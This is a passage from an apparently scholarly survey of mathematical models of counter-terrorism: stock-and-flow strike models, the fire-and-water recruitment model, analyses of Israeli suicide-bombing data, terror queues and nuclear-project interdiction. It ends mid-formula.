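Keohane and Zeckhauser include political obstacles in the cost of a strike. They think Al Qaeda's capacity was probably much the same in April 2001 as in October 2001, but that the September attacks greatly reduced the political obstacles to invading Afghanistan. A lower cost lowers the trigger, so a stock that did not justify an invasion in the spring could justify one in the autumn without having grown. The 1998 embassy bombings and the later attack on the USS Cole had apparently not reduced the cost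 enough.

The 9/11 Commission's findings support part of this account. The Commission found that officials in both the Clinton and Bush administrations had regarded a full invasion as practically inconceivable before September 2001.

The simulation's figures, however, do not easily explain years of inaction. Without random variation or flow control, the trigger is about 496 when a strike costs 13,000. Quadrupling the cost raises the trigger only to about 522, which the group reaches around four months later. This is because harm doubles every 14 units and soon outweighs even a very high strike cost. For political cost to explain the long delay, it must have been enormous before September 2001, or harm must rise much less steeply than in the simulation. Officials may also have underestimated the threat.

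### How steeply harm rises

Keohane and Zeckhauser call their parameters arbitrary, and the formula for harm is extreme. Doubling the stock from 250 to 500 multiplies harm by about 270,000. If the government did nothing between strikes, half the harm of a three-year cycle would occur in its last nine weeks. The discount rate is also high, at about 26 per cent a year if a period is a week, compared with 4 per cent in the cocaine models.

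If harm were proportional to the stock, the fixed cost of a strike would still produce a trigger, but flow control should be strongest right after a strike and then decline. Every unit would do the same harm per week, and the units that arrived soonest after a strike would have the longest time to do it. The advice to increase flow control while the group recovers therefore depends on harm rising faster than the stock.

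Evidence on past attacks gives that assumption only partial support. *The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations* (Clauset and Gleditsch, 2009) examined attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2008 and found that larger and more experienced groups attacked more often, but that their individual attacks were no more severe. Total harm could still rise faster than the stock if attacks become frequent enough. But the finding weakens the argument from September 11, which relied on a stronger organisation carrying out a far more destructive attack.

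The 9/11 Commission described a group of attackers too few to fill a platoon, backed by resources that were trivial by the standards of governments. If a small stock can produce such an attack, waiting for the trigger is more dangerous than the simulation implies. Clauset and Gleditsch find that attacks help groups grow, so the drift may increase with the stock instead of staying constant. In that case, early flow control would be more valuable, as early prevention was against cocaine.

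The harm a stock does also depends on how people protect themselves, which Keohane and Zeckhauser examine in a separate model. Suppose that moving out of a city costs each firm 10 a year. Firms leave until the expected harm from staying falls to 10, because a less crowded city is a less attractive target. If the government then halves the chance of an attack at every level of crowding, firms return until the expected harm is 10 again. When all firms are identical, none gains unless protection is good enough to keep expected harm below 10 even after every firm has returned. Some benefit can remain if moving costs differ, but a harm formula that ignores these responses will overstate the benefit of reducing the stock.

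### An adversary that expects the strike

In the model, the group grows at the same average rate however close it is to the size that triggers an invasion. A real organisation that expected this response could hide part of its strength, stop growing just below that size, limit the scale of its attacks or attack first. Keohane and Zeckhauser point out that if terrorist attacks make strikes against the group politically easier, terrorism undermines itself, but a group that understood this would try not to provoke an invasion.

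By dispersing, an adversary can also weaken the economies of scale that make strikes attractive. According to United Nations monitors quoted in Business Today's *UN links Delhi's Red Fort blast* (2026), Al Qaeda's South Asian branch now works in small, scattered cells instead of large units. Once an army has arrived, searching one more camp may take little extra effort, but finding one more cell in another city can require a new investigation. If the effort a strike requires rises in this way with the number of targets, continuous enforcement and flow control become more attractive again.

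In the game-theory model of *Terrorists’ Eradication Versus Perpetual Terror War* (2013), a government and a terrorist organisation both plan ahead, and repeated strikes are only one possible outcome. The war continues in one equilibrium, but under some conditions a government strike destroys all the organisation's resources.

Planning also makes deterrence possible. Keohane and Zeckhauser largely dismiss threats of retaliation, because terrorists are hard to find, have few assets they value for their own sake and may welcome martyrdom. Trager argues in *Deterring Terrorism* that powerful states can still threaten a group's political aims, and that these threats offer the best chance of breaking up cooperation between groups. If Trager is right, a credible threat could reduce the danger from a group without removing any of its members or weapons.

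### When a strike does not last

The simulation assumes that every strike succeeds at once and leaves a stock of 250. Keohane and colleagues also consider strikes that take time and have uncertain costs, but the stock still ends at the intended level. If each strike had only a 50 per cent chance of success and the government could repeat it immediately, the expected cost of a success would double from 13,000 to 26,000. It would be higher still if a failed strike scattered the group and made the next attempt more costly.

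Al Qaeda has outlasted the campaign that began in 2001. The conflict monitor ACLED reports that it still operates in Afghanistan under Taliban rule (cited in Rahmati, *25 Years After 9/11, Al-Qaeda Remains Active in Afghanistan*, 2026). A United Nations report of August 2026, described in BolNews' *UN Report* (2026), cites one member state's claim that Al Qaeda has trained Pakistani Taliban fighters there. The group's survival alone does not contradict Keohane and Zeckhauser, who expected groups to recover between strikes. The almost twenty years that American forces stayed are harder to reconcile with their model, because a government deciding whether to invade in 2001 could not have treated the cost as known and one-off.

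A strike can also increase the drift by creating recruits, an effect that Caulkins, Grass and colleagues (2008) model in *Optimizing counter-terror operations*. The group would then return to the trigger sooner, and the government would have to strike again earlier than planned.

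## Counter-terror operations that create recruits

A drone strike that kills ten members of a militant group may also kill bystanders, and some of the bystanders' relatives may then join the group. The strike leaves the group smaller only if fewer than ten join. Caulkins and colleagues built their 2008 model around this problem. They distinguish "fire" tactics, which cause significant collateral damage and provoke recruitment, from "water" tactics, which leave innocent people alone and do not provoke recruitment. Fire tactics include drone killings, indiscriminate checkpoints and aggressive road blockades. Water tactics are mainly intelligence-based arrests of particular suspects.

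Water and fire are both interdiction, but in the basic equation water raises only the removal rate e, while fire raises both e and the inflow a. Bayón and colleagues later restated the model, corrected one of its formulas and calculated its solutions more precisely.

### The equation and its parameters

The stock, x, is the organisation's strength, which includes money and weapons as well as active members. Its unit is the size the organisation would eventually reach if the government did nothing, so x = 0.5 means half that size. If u is the effort the government puts into water and v the effort it puts into fire, the stock changes as follows:

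dx/dt = [τ + kx^α(1 + ρv)] − [μx + βx^θ ln(1 + u) + γx ln(1 + v)]

The first two terms represent people joining the organisation. A trickle, τ, joins regardless of its size, but existing members recruit nearly everyone else. Because α is below 1, an organisation ten times as large attracts only about 5.6 times as many recruits. Each unit of fire raises this recruitment by a proportion ρ.

The other three terms are losses. A fixed share of members, μ, leaves each year for their own reasons. Water removes only slightly more members from a large organisation than from a small one. Fire removes a share of the organisation, so it removes ten times as many members from one ten times as large. Losses from fire and water grow with the logarithm of effort, so each further unit of effort removes fewer members than the last, but provoked recruitment grows in direct proportion to fire.

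The government minimises

∫ exp(−rt)(cx + u² + v²) dt, from now into the indefinite future,

where c is the yearly harm per unit of stock. A unit of water effort costs the same as a unit of fire effort. Water is the more expensive tactic only because its efficiency, β, is lower.

| Symbol | Meaning | Base value |
|---|---|---|
| r | Discount rate | 0.05 |
| c | Yearly harm per unit of stock | 1 |
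| τ | Constant inflow | 0.00001 |
| ρ | Rise in recruitment per unit of fire | 1 |
| k | Recruitment by existing members | 0.05 |
| α | How strongly recruitment grows with the stock | 0.75 |
| μ | Decay rate | 0.05 |
| β | Efficiency of water | 0.01 |
| θ | How strongly removals by water grow with the stock | 0.1 |
| γ | Efficiency of fire | 0.1 |

Several of these values follow from round-number assumptions. Setting k equal to μ makes the uncontrolled size 1. Fire is ten times as powerful as water against an organisation of that size, and about as powerful as water against one a tenth that size. The modellers chose ρ so that fire would add 20 to 30 per cent to recruitment.

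### When force enlarges the group

Because costs are quadratic, the first small amount of fire costs almost nothing. Per unit of effort, it removes γx members and provokes ρkx^α others to join. It therefore shrinks the organisation only if

γx > ρkx^α, or x > (ρk/γ)^(1/(1 − α)).

With the base values, this switching point is (0.05/0.1)⁴ = 0.0625. If an organisation would grow to 1,000 members when left alone, the government should not use fire until the organisation has more than about 62 members, because below that size any amount of fire creates more members than it removes.

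Small groups are poor targets for fire because they recruit more people per member. With 62 members, the organisation attracts about a tenth of its size each year, compared with a twentieth at 1,000 members. The same percentage rise in recruitment therefore adds more people relative to the number that fire can remove. A similar comparison applies to any measure that may increase the inflow it is meant to reduce, such as restrictions that drive scientists to a rival's programme.

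The formula for the switching point includes neither the harm, c, nor the discount rate. Two governments that value the harm differently should therefore start using fire at the same size, but use different amounts above it. Unlike the switching point, a tipping threshold shifts with the value placed on the harm.

Errors in ρ or α matter much more. The formula gives these switching points when the other values stay the same:

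| | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 | α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.004 | 0.000001 |
| ρ = 1 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.001 |
| ρ = 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Doubling ρ, the strength of the backlash, from its base value rules out fire at every size up to the one the organisation would reach if left uncontrolled. Halving ρ allows fire against a group of about four members that could grow to 1,000. The switching point therefore gives almost no guidance to a security service that knows ρ only to within a factor of two.

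The quality of recruits is a similar source of uncertainty, because the equation counts a newcomer the same as an experienced bomb-maker. If fire kills experienced members and attracts untrained ones, the group may lose capability even as its numbers grow. Counting each provoked recruit as half a member has the same effect as halving ρ.

Fire can be excessive even against a large organisation. When the organisation is at its uncontrolled size, each additional unit of fire adds more members than it removes once v exceeds 1. When v reaches about 2.5, the whole campaign provokes enough recruits to replace everyone it removes. Money spent on fire also can't be spent on water. Net of the recruits it provokes, a first unit of fire achieves more than a first unit of water only if the organisation is above about 28 per cent of its uncontrolled size.

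### Containment or near-eradication

The model has two stable steady states. At the high one, the stock is 0.618, water effort is 0.068 and fire effort is 0.146. For an organisation that would otherwise have 1,000 members, the equation gives the following yearly flows at that point:

| Flow | Members per year |
|---|---|
| Ordinary recruitment | +34.8 |
| Recruitment provoked by fire | +5.1 |
| Ordinary departures | −30.9 |
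| Removal by water | −0.6 |
| Removal by fire | −8.4 |

Fire provokes about six people to join for every ten it removes, but it is still worthwhile here because its net effect is about five times that of water. Together, the two tactics hold the organisation at 618 members and reduce the total yearly cost from 1 to about 0.64.

The shadow price at this point is about 15.3. With the same departures and removals, the basic equation would give only about 8.8, because it leaves out the new members that each member brings in. When they are included, the effect of one extra member on the organisation's size fades by only about 1.5 per cent a year, so the shadow price is 1/(0.05 + 0.015).

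At the low steady state, the stock is about 0.0000008, with a water effort of about 0.005 and no fire. In the example, this stock equals less than a thousandth of a member, so in practice the organisation is gone and the government keeps a light watch in case it returns.

The group's starting size determines which of the two the government should aim for. Caulkins and colleagues found a tipping threshold at about 0.013, or 13 members. Below it, the government should nearly eradicate the group using only water, because the group is far too small for fire. Just stopping a group of 13 from growing requires a water effort of about 0.22, more than three times what the government uses against 618 members.

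Above the threshold, the cheapest plan is to let the organisation grow and to use fire only once it has more than about 62 members. The organisation eventually settles at 618 members, so a government that discovers a group of 50 should accept a twelvefold increase.

That advice depends on very slow growth. Under the equation, a group of 13 would take about 114 years to reach 500 members without controls, and at a discount rate of 5 per cent, harm that far in the future counts for little. The group in Keohane and Zeckhauser's simulation can rebuild from 250 units to 500 in a little over three years. With faster growth, the costs of containment would come sooner, but eradication would also be harder, so the threshold could move either way.

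Choosing well also helps only modestly near the threshold. If the group starts with 13 members, the best plan has a total cost of about 1.1, compared with about 1.35 for never acting.

### The missing factor and the test of optimality

Above the switching point, the best amount of fire is

v = ¼[√((ρkx^αL − 2)² + 8γxL) − ρkx^αL − 2],

where L is the shadow price. According to Bayón and colleagues, whose paper appeared in a journal in 2019, the 2008 paper left out the L in the term ρkx^αL outside the square root. This prevented its authors from calculating the switching point exactly. (Bayón and colleagues have a misprint of their own at this step, with the letter ν where γ should be.)

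The faulty formula as printed would nearly double the amount of fire at the high steady state, from 0.146 to about 0.27. But the steady states in the 2008 paper match the corrected ones to within rounding, so the mistake was probably in the printed formula and not in the calculations.

Pontryagin's conditions cannot settle whether the containment plan is optimal, so Bayón and colleagues also applied Arrow's condition. The analyst substitutes the best controls into H, the present cost plus the value of the change in the stock, and checks whether the result is convex in the stock, meaning that its graph never bends downwards. If it is, and a condition on the distant future also holds, the plan is optimal. Bayón and colleagues could not guarantee convexity for the containment plan, but they add that the curvature is so close to zero that they cannot rule out that the plan is optimal.

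They then replaced the harm cx with cx², arguing that members who share information and work together do more harm than the same number acting alone. The high steady state barely changes, with a stock of 0.605, a water effort of 0.081 and a fire effort of 0.163. The revised model passes the test near this solution, so no small change to the plan would improve it. A very different plan, such as eradication, could still be better. The result also does not apply to the original harm function.

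Bayón and colleagues also asked how a government could bring the high steady state down to 0.40. It could raise the efficiency of fire from 0.10 to 0.141, or double the efficiency of water to 0.02 and raise that of fire only to 0.125. The yearly cost is about 0.43 either way, so they conclude that the government can choose on ethical or social grounds. But harm from the organisation makes up more than nine-tenths of that cost, so plans that reach the same stock are bound to cost about the same. The figure also excludes what the government spends on making either tactic more efficient.

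### Bystanders and reputation

In the model, harm to bystanders matters only if it leads people to join the organisation. Suppose that the government also counts the harm itself, at b per unit of fire. A first unit of fire is then worthwhile only if

L(γx − ρkx^α) > b.

At the high steady state, the left side is about 0.41. If b is larger than that, the government should not use fire against an organisation of 618 members, even though fire would shrink it. At the recommended 0.146 units of fire, this limit equals 0.06 a year of harm to bystanders, about a tenth of the harm the organisation does. Without fire the organisation would grow, and fire might become worthwhile again at a larger size. Once the calculation includes b, the decision to start using fire depends on the shadow price, and therefore on how the government values terrorist harm.

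Force can also reduce the public support that a government's other operations need. *Optimal control of terrorism and global reputation* (Caulkins, Tragler and colleagues, 2009) extended the approach by making reputation a second stock alongside the terrorist organisation. In a model of this kind, described in *A review of mechanistic and data-driven models of terrorism and radicalization* (2019), public support returns towards a maximum when nothing disturbs it, and overaggressive operations reduce it. Higher support makes operations more effective, because agencies may get larger budgets and the public may help to find fugitives or report suspicious activity.

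With some parameter values, the government keeps public support and suppresses terrorism, while with others, public opinion turns against it and the terrorists thrive. With still others, the outcome depends on initial conditions, and strong public support at the start is crucial. Two governments with identical tools, facing identical groups, can then get opposite results because one started with more support.

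In the fire-and-water model, provoked recruitment stops as soon as fire stops, although the people who have already joined remain. If the model includes a stock of reputation, the harm lasts longer, because a damaged reputation weakens later operations, including careful arrests, until it recovers. An unpopular government may therefore do better to rebuild support before it uses force. Singer (2009), in *Optimal controls in multi-stage models of terrorism*, explored a related reason to wait, which is that a delay could make fire and water more effective, and let the government choose when to begin using them together.

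The government may also have to satisfy both the wider public and the community sheltering the terrorists, as in another model described in *A review of mechanistic and data-driven models of terrorism and radicalization*. The public supports operations that reduce the risk of attack, so tougher operations can win its approval. But they can also alienate the sheltering community, whose cooperation the government needs, and make later operations harder.

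### Evidence of backlash

The best-documented case in *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, 2023) is the American air raid on Libya in April 1986. The United States was retaliating for the bombing of a West Berlin discotheque, which it believed Libya had supported, and Britain let American aircraft use its bases. Terrorist attacks on American and British interests rose sharply in the three months after the raid, then returned to their earlier average within about a year. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler report a similar pattern after Israeli raids on Palestinian groups. As an example of recruitment itself, they cite the Palestinians who joined terrorist groups after the German police operation against the hostage-takers at the 1972 Munich Olympics.

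The Libyan case shows a backlash in attacks, but is weak evidence of the provoked recruitment in the model. If members leave at 5 per cent a year, about 95 per cent of new recruits would remain a year later, so attacks should have stayed high if they were proportional to membership. Instead, attacks quickly returned to average, which suggests that existing members, or the states backing them, became more active for a while, perhaps by bringing forward attacks they had already planned. In that case the raid temporarily raised the harm per unit of stock, and ρ could be close to zero.

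Attack counts can't settle whether a raid created recruits. Recruits who need years of training would not affect the first year's figures, and a raid may remove enough capability that attacks don't rise even when new members join. Governments also tend to retaliate when attacks are already frequent, so some of the later attacks would have happened without the raid if violence was already rising, as would some of the later decline if it had just peaked.

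An operation shrinks the organisation only if it removes more people than it provokes to join, so a better test would compare those two numbers. Israeli data on killings and arrests come closer to such a test because they separate the two tactics. A raid on a state sponsor provides little evidence about operations against the group itself, because it may not remove any members.

Computer simulations offer some support for restraint. In *Non-Disruptive Tactics of Suppression Are Superior in Countering Terrorism*, Siegel (2011) simulated people whose decisions to take part in violence depend on what others in their network do. Tactics that left people in the network nearly always worked better than tactics that removed them, and their advantage grew as people became more inclined to take part. This distinction doesn't match the one between fire and water, because even a careful arrest takes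 someone out of the network. The result therefore supports winning people over more than it supports arrests. The simulations also don't measure how many recruits real operations create.

The assumption that water provokes nobody is also doubtful, because intelligence is sometimes wrong and police who arrest an innocent person may anger a whole neighbourhood. If water also drives recruitment, the government should use less of it, especially against very small groups, where the model uses nothing else.

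The evidence for a short-lived rise in attacks after some retaliatory raids is stronger than the evidence for a lasting rise in recruitment. Because the studies mostly count attacks rather than recruits, they do not justify treating ρ as zero, but they do not justify the base value of 1 either. Halving or doubling that value can reverse the advice on fire, so the model is more useful for identifying what a government needs to measure than for deciding when to strike.

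Backlash also affects how countries share the work of counter-terrorism. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler point out that when a group threatens several countries, all of them benefit if one weakens it, so each is tempted to leave that to the others. But the attacks on British interests after the Libyan raid suggest that backlash falls mainly on the countries that take part. Each government may therefore use less force than would be best for the threatened countries as a whole, even where force would shrink the group.

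## Suicide bombings in Israel: estimating a stock nobody can see

Researchers had an unusual chance to estimate a hostile group's stock during the second Palestinian uprising, which began in 2000, because they had monthly figures for suicide bombings, preventive arrests and targeted killings (the Israeli government's planned killings of particular suspects). In *What Happened to Suicide Bombings in Israel?*, Kaplan, Mintz and colleagues (2005) analysed the figures for 2001 to 2003. Bombings increased until March 2002, then fell steeply until the end of 2003. The researchers assumed that the attack rate depended on the "terror stock", the number of terrorists available to plan and carry out bombings, and used the attack figures to estimate how arrests and targeted killings had each changed that stock.

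### From attacks to members

A minimal model illustrates the method:

expected attacks in month t = bSₜ

Sₜ₊₁ = Sₜ + R − jAₜ + gKₜ

S is the stock of members, and b is the number of attacks per member per month. R is ordinary recruitment minus departures, A is the number of arrests, and K is the number of killings. Each arrest removes j members, and each killing adds g members, which is the number of recruits it provokes minus the one person killed. Nobody observes S, so the analyst guesses the starting stock and the constants, calculates the expected attacks for every month, and adjusts the guesses until the actual counts are as probable as possible.

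Suppose a group has 200 members and b is 0.02, so it carries out four bombings a month on average. If the army arrests 40 members while ten people join, the stock falls to 170 and expected bombings to 3.4 a month. If the army also kills ten members and each death attracts two recruits, the stock falls only to 180 and expected bombings to 3.6.

A group of 400 members who are each half as active would produce the same attacks, if recruitment, arrests and killings also had twice the effect on its size. Attack data can therefore show how a tactic changes the attack rate, but the number of members must come from another source. Chance also hides small changes. When four attacks are expected in a month, the actual count is below two or above six about one month in five, and the Israeli series covers only 36 months.

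Kaplan and colleagues estimated that targeted killings provoked enough recruitment to increase the rate of bombings. In the minimal model, g would be above zero, meaning each killing attracted more than one replacement. Israeli actions as a whole still reduced bombings over time, and the researchers attributed most of the reduction to preventive arrests.

To their surprise, this recruitment was associated with the deaths of suspected terrorists but not with those of Palestinian civilians. This fits the fire-and-water model's conclusion in favor of arrests, but not its premise that harm to bystanders drives recruitment.

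The recruits are inferred from the attacks. Existing members may have brought planned attacks forward, as after the Libyan raid, and a model with a constant b would attribute the extra bombings to new recruits.

*Tactical Prevention of Suicide Bombings in Israel*, by Kaplan, Mintz and Mishal (2006), again used monthly data for 2001 to 2003, but with a family of "shot-noise" models, in which each event shifts the attack rate by an amount that then fades. Arrests again appeared to lower the rate, and more bombings again followed killings. The result therefore holds under a different type of model, but the second analysis is not independent evidence because it covers the same uprising and years.

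Kaplan, Mintz and Mishal also found limited evidence that Israel intercepted a larger share of bombers when it expected more attacks. If the chance of interception were 20 per cent with five attempts a month and 60 per cent with ten, four bombers would get through in both cases. An analyst could then infer little about the size of a large stock from successful attacks alone, and would need to count failed attempts as well.

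### The barrier and other explanations

At the end of March 2002 the Israeli army re-entered the main West Bank cities. It made mass arrests while also imposing curfews, setting up roadblocks and keeping a constant military presence, so in a statistical model that includes only arrests and killings, the estimated effect of arrests may include the effects of the other measures.

The barrier between Israel and the West Bank cannot explain why the decline began, since construction started only in mid-2002 and the first long section took about a year to finish, but it may explain part of the later decline. Martin (2023), in *Preventing Suicide Attacks by Terrorists*, places the peak in 2002 and 2003 and the decline between 2003 and 2005. On those dates, the barrier could explain more of the decline than if it had started in spring 2002. In the minimal model, a barrier lowers b because the same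 members complete fewer attacks. If expected attacks fall from four a month to one and the barrier has halved b, the stock has fallen from 200 to 100. An analyst who holds b constant would conclude that the stock had fallen to 50, and would overestimate the effect of the arrests.

Israel also demolished the houses of suicide terrorists and terror operatives. *Counter-Suicide-Terrorism* (Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor, 2014) compared places and periods with different numbers of demolitions and found that punitive demolitions caused an immediate, significant fall in suicide attacks. Comparing places gives stronger evidence than following a single national series, because a change that affects the whole country in the same month can't explain differences between districts. Demolishing a house doesn't remove anyone from a terrorist group, so the effect presumably came from deterrence, which a model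 of capacity alone leaves out.

Leaders may also decide to attack less. Gupta and Mundra (2005), in *Suicide Bombing as a Strategic Weapon*, studied the Palestinian Islamist groups Hamas and Islamic Jihad from 1991 to 2003 and concluded that both used suicide bombings deliberately. Bombings could therefore stop for a while even as the stock stayed the same or grew. *The impact of counterterrorism and strain on Palestinian terrorism* (2008) criticizes the field's reliance on the terror-stock model for a related reason. It treats terrorism as collective action and examines non-violent and socioeconomic measures as well as force.

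Researchers disagree most about targeted killings. Hafez and Hatfield (2006), in *Do Targeted Assassinations Work*, found that they neither raised nor lowered Palestinian violence, in the short or the long run. Jaeger and Paserman (2009), in *The Shape of Things to Come?*, found that killing Palestinian leaders reduced actual violence. Intended violence rose with the number of killings when there were few, and fell when there were many. Kirchofer, in *Targeted Killings and Compellence*, suggests that a long campaign might work differently from a single strike because a group that fears losing its whole leadership may restrain itself to protect its cause.

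Some of this disagreement arises because the studies measure different things, such as killings of leaders or of suspects, and attempted or completed bombings. Timing is also a problem, because if Israeli intelligence learned of a coming wave of attacks and the government responded with killings, attacks would follow the killings even if the killings had prevented some of them. The same bias applies to arrests, but attacks fell after arrests, so that finding is harder to dismiss on these grounds. The evidence that arrests reduced attacks is therefore better than the evidence that killings increased them, though how much of the decline arrests explain is uncertain.

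### Plots waiting for an agent

A security service could also estimate the threat from its own case files. *Terror Queues* (Kaplan 2010) shows how to do this with queueing theory, using largely hypothetical numbers because the real files are secret. The customers are terror plots and the servers are undercover agents or informants. A plot waits undetected until a free agent finds it or the plotters attack. An agent who finds a plot stays with it until the police stop it, and cannot look for others in the meantime. Unlike customers in an ordinary queue, plots can wait even while agents are free, because the agents have to find them first.

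The average flows are

dX/dt = a − mX − kX(f − Y)

dY/dt = kX(f − Y) − nY

X is the number of undetected plots, and Y is the number of detected plots, which is also the number of busy agents. There are a total of f agents, and new plots begin at a rate of a per year. Undetected plots turn into attacks at rate m, each free agent finds each undetected plot at rate k, and the police close detected cases at rate n. The model assumes the police always close a detected case in time to prevent the attack.

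In Kaplan's example, 100 new plots begin each year, a plot takes an average of one year from conception to attack (m = 1), the detection rate is 0.1, and a case takes three months to close (n = 4). With 30 agents, half are busy on average and 40 plots are undetected. The same equations give the other rows below.

| Agents | Busy agents | Undetected plots | Attacks per year | Plots stopped per year |
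|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 74 | 74 | 26 |
| 30 | 15 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| 60 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 120 | 22.7 | 9 | 9 | 91 |

The first 30 agents prevent 60 attacks a year and the next 30 prevent only 20, because fewer plots are left to find.

Closing cases faster also adds capacity. If the police took six weeks per case instead of three months, 30 agents would hold attacks to about 32 a year, almost as few as with ten extra agents. Obstacles that double the time a plot takes, as checkpoints might, would reduce attacks from 40 to 29 a year, but the number of undetected plots would rise from 40 to 58 because each one stays in preparation longer. A barrier that slows bombers can therefore make arrests more productive, which is another reason it is hard to divide credit for the Israeli decline between the barrier and the arrests.

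### False leads and the limits of inference

Agents also waste time on plots that aren't real, sometimes because terrorists spread false information on purpose. Kaplan illustrates this with Israeli figures for 2000 to 2007, when on average 19 suicide bombings succeeded each year and the security services stopped another 66. Kaplan assumes that there are 50 teams of agents and informants, that a bombing takes three months to prepare, that a case takes about three weeks to resolve, and that only one in ten of the plots the teams resolve is real. On these figures, about four teams are following real plots, 37 are following false ones, and fewer than nine are free to search.

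Without the false leads, the same equations give between four and five successful bombings a year instead of 19, with no additional teams. The size of the drop depends on the invented inputs, but false leads are a real problem. Kaplan (2026), in slides also titled *Terror Queues*, quotes a United States Justice Department audit of about 108,000 potential terrorism-related threats that the FBI recorded between July 2004 and November 2007. The overwhelming majority had no connection to terrorism.

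Kaplan originally wanted to infer the number of undetected plots from the number of busy agents. In the 30-agent example, every two additional busy agents imply about one more undetected plot. But the correlation is only about 0.21, so knowing how many agents are busy today reduces the standard deviation of the estimate only from 6.8 plots to 6.7. Most of the information comes from long-run averages, such as the number of attacks, the number of closed cases and how long plots take. When every agent is always busy, the number of busy agents gives no information about how many plots they are missing.

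Long-run averages are misleading when the threat changes, so a service that relies on its own files will underestimate a growing threat and overestimate a fading one. Kaplan simulated an agency that estimates the rate of new plots from one year of attacks and detections. When the true rate jumped from 100 to 150, the agency's estimate reached only 125 after a year, and it expected about 56 undetected plots when there were about 65. When the true rate fell to 50, it expected 26 undetected plots when there were 19.

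For the United States, Kaplan used a simpler method, multiplying the number of plots that begin each year by their average duration to estimate how many are in progress at any time. Court records and known attacks showed 35 jihadist plots against targets in the country over the 9.8 years after September 2001. For 30 of them, Kaplan used indictments and press reports to find the earliest and latest plausible start dates, which gave an average duration of 270 days. The estimate is therefore 35/9.8 × 270/365, or about 2.6 plots at any time, with a cautious upper limit of seven. The records don't include plots that were abandoned before anyone noticed them. Kaplan also points out that so small a number can be used to argue either that counter-terrorism spending is excessive or that it is working.

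### How many agents, and when

Seidl, Kaplan and colleagues (2016) turned the queue into an optimal-control problem, in which the government chooses how many agents to deploy over time to balance the damage from attacks against the cost of preventing them. They found that the best number is generally not proportional to the number of undetected plots. A government should deploy many agents against terrorists who are moderately efficient at mounting attacks, and relatively few against those who are very slow or very fast.

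How long plots take matters to staffing as much as how many there are. In Kaplan's example, raising the force from 30 agents to 40 would prevent about nine more attacks a year if plots took a year. If plots took ten years, it would prevent fewer than six, because the first 30 agents would already find nearly all of them. If plots took five weeks, it would prevent about five, because most attacks would happen before agents could find the plotters.

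Seidl and colleagues also examined a rule that successful attacks must never increase. The rule is politically attractive, but it can leave society much worse off than a forward-looking plan that lets attacks rise for a time.

### When the terrorists also plan

All these calculations assume that terrorists do not adjust the rate at which plots arrive. *Differential terror queue games* (Wrzaczek, Kaplan and colleagues, 2017) drops that assumption. It uses a differential game, in which terrorists continuously choose how many attacks to attempt and the government continuously chooses how many agents to field, each taking the other's behaviour into account. The solution depends on what each side can observe. Terrorists act differently when the government reacts to every change than when it fixes its staffing in advance, because they can allow for an expected reaction before they act.

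In Kaplan's example, if terrorists doubled their plots from 100 a year to 200 against 30 agents, successful attacks would nearly triple, from 40 to 112, because more agents would be tied up on cases and each plot would be likelier to succeed. A group that can save its plots and launch them together therefore has a reason to do so, and the government has a reason to keep spare agents, even if they look idle in quiet periods. The Israeli finding that interception improved as expected attacks increased points the other way. Both can be true if Israel moved people and money into prevention when it saw a wave coming, because Kaplan's example assumes a fixed number of agents.

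In a Stackelberg game, the leader commits to a strategy first, taking into account that the follower will respond as well as it can. Behrens, who led the 2000 cocaine study, and co-authors modelled the conflict between Western governments and an international terrorist organisation as such a game. In their model, reducing the organisation's ability to replace the people it lost had a large effect on the long-run outcome, while even the best pacing of counter-terror operations barely changed it.

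The queue leads to a similar result. Suppose the government doubles its agents from 30 to 60 and the terrorists want to keep carrying out 40 attacks a year. They can do it by starting 160 plots a year instead of 100, but they then lose 120 plots to the police instead of 60. If they can replace the people lost in all 120 plots, the additional agents do not reduce attacks. If they can replace only the people lost in 60 plots, as before, they can start about 73 plots a year and attacks fall to about 13.

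## A first nuclear weapon: delaying a project

A state has no first nuclear weapon until it completes a long chain of tasks, whereas a terrorist group that loses half its members can still carry out attacks. An outside government can seldom make any of those tasks impossible, so its interference usually only delays the project.

Suppose a weapon does no harm until it is ready, T years from now, and then does harm h every year. Discounted to today at a rate r, the total harm is (h/r) × exp(−rT). If r is 5 per cent, a one-year delay reduces this total by about 5 per cent, whatever T is. If there is also a 10 per cent chance each year that a treaty, a change of government or something else ends the programme before the weapon is ready, the same delay reduces the expected harm by about 14 per cent. Delay is therefore worth most to a government that has some other prospect of ending the programme.

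### Why the longest task can be the wrong target

Project planners draw a network of tasks, with links showing which ones must finish before others can start. The longest chain through the network is the critical path, and its length sets the finishing date. A task off the critical path has slack, meaning it can slip by some amount without delaying the project.

Suppose a state can make a key ingredient by method A or method B while building the necessary equipment, C. Final assembly, D, needs both. Without interference, the state chooses method A and finishes in 24 + 6 = 30 months. The table shows what happens if an outside government interferes with one task and the state then changes its plans.

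| Task | Normal length (months) | Delay to the task | Project finishes in | Delay to the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: first method | 24 | 12 | 33 | 3 |
| B: second method | 27 | 12 | 30 | 0 |
| C: equipment | 20 | 12 | 38 | 8 |
| D: assembly | 6 | 4 | 34 | 4 |

A is the longest task in the original plan, but delaying it by a year delays the project by only three months, because the state switches to method B. The best target is C, although it is not on the critical path. C has four months of slack, so delaying it by a year delays the project by eight months.

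Delaying both A and B sets the state back 12 months, while delaying A alone sets it back three and delaying B alone has no effect. Delaying one of two routes therefore achieves little unless the other is delayed too. If secrecy keeps the state from discovering the delay to A in time to switch routes, it finishes in 42 months instead of 33, and A becomes the best single target.

### A proliferator who sees the interference and replans

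In *Interdicting a Nuclear-Weapons Project*, Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2009) apply this reasoning to a complete weapons programme. They report that military planners typically pick the critical tasks they can delay longest. As the example shows, this can be a mistake. In their model, an interdictor first chooses which tasks to delay. The proliferator, the state seeking the weapon, sees the choice and replans to finish as early as possible. It can change its method of enrichment, the process that makes uranium usable in a weapon, and it can spend more to speed up particular tasks.

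This is a Stackelberg game with the interdictor as leader. The interdictor wants the largest possible value of the proliferator's smallest possible finishing time:

max over x [ min over R, y, t of t(end) ]

Here xᵢ is 1 if the interdictor delays task i and 0 if not. The proliferator chooses the enrichment route R, the number of weeks yᵢ by which it shortens each task, and the starting times tᵢ. Three limits apply:

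Σ vᵢxᵢ ≤ V

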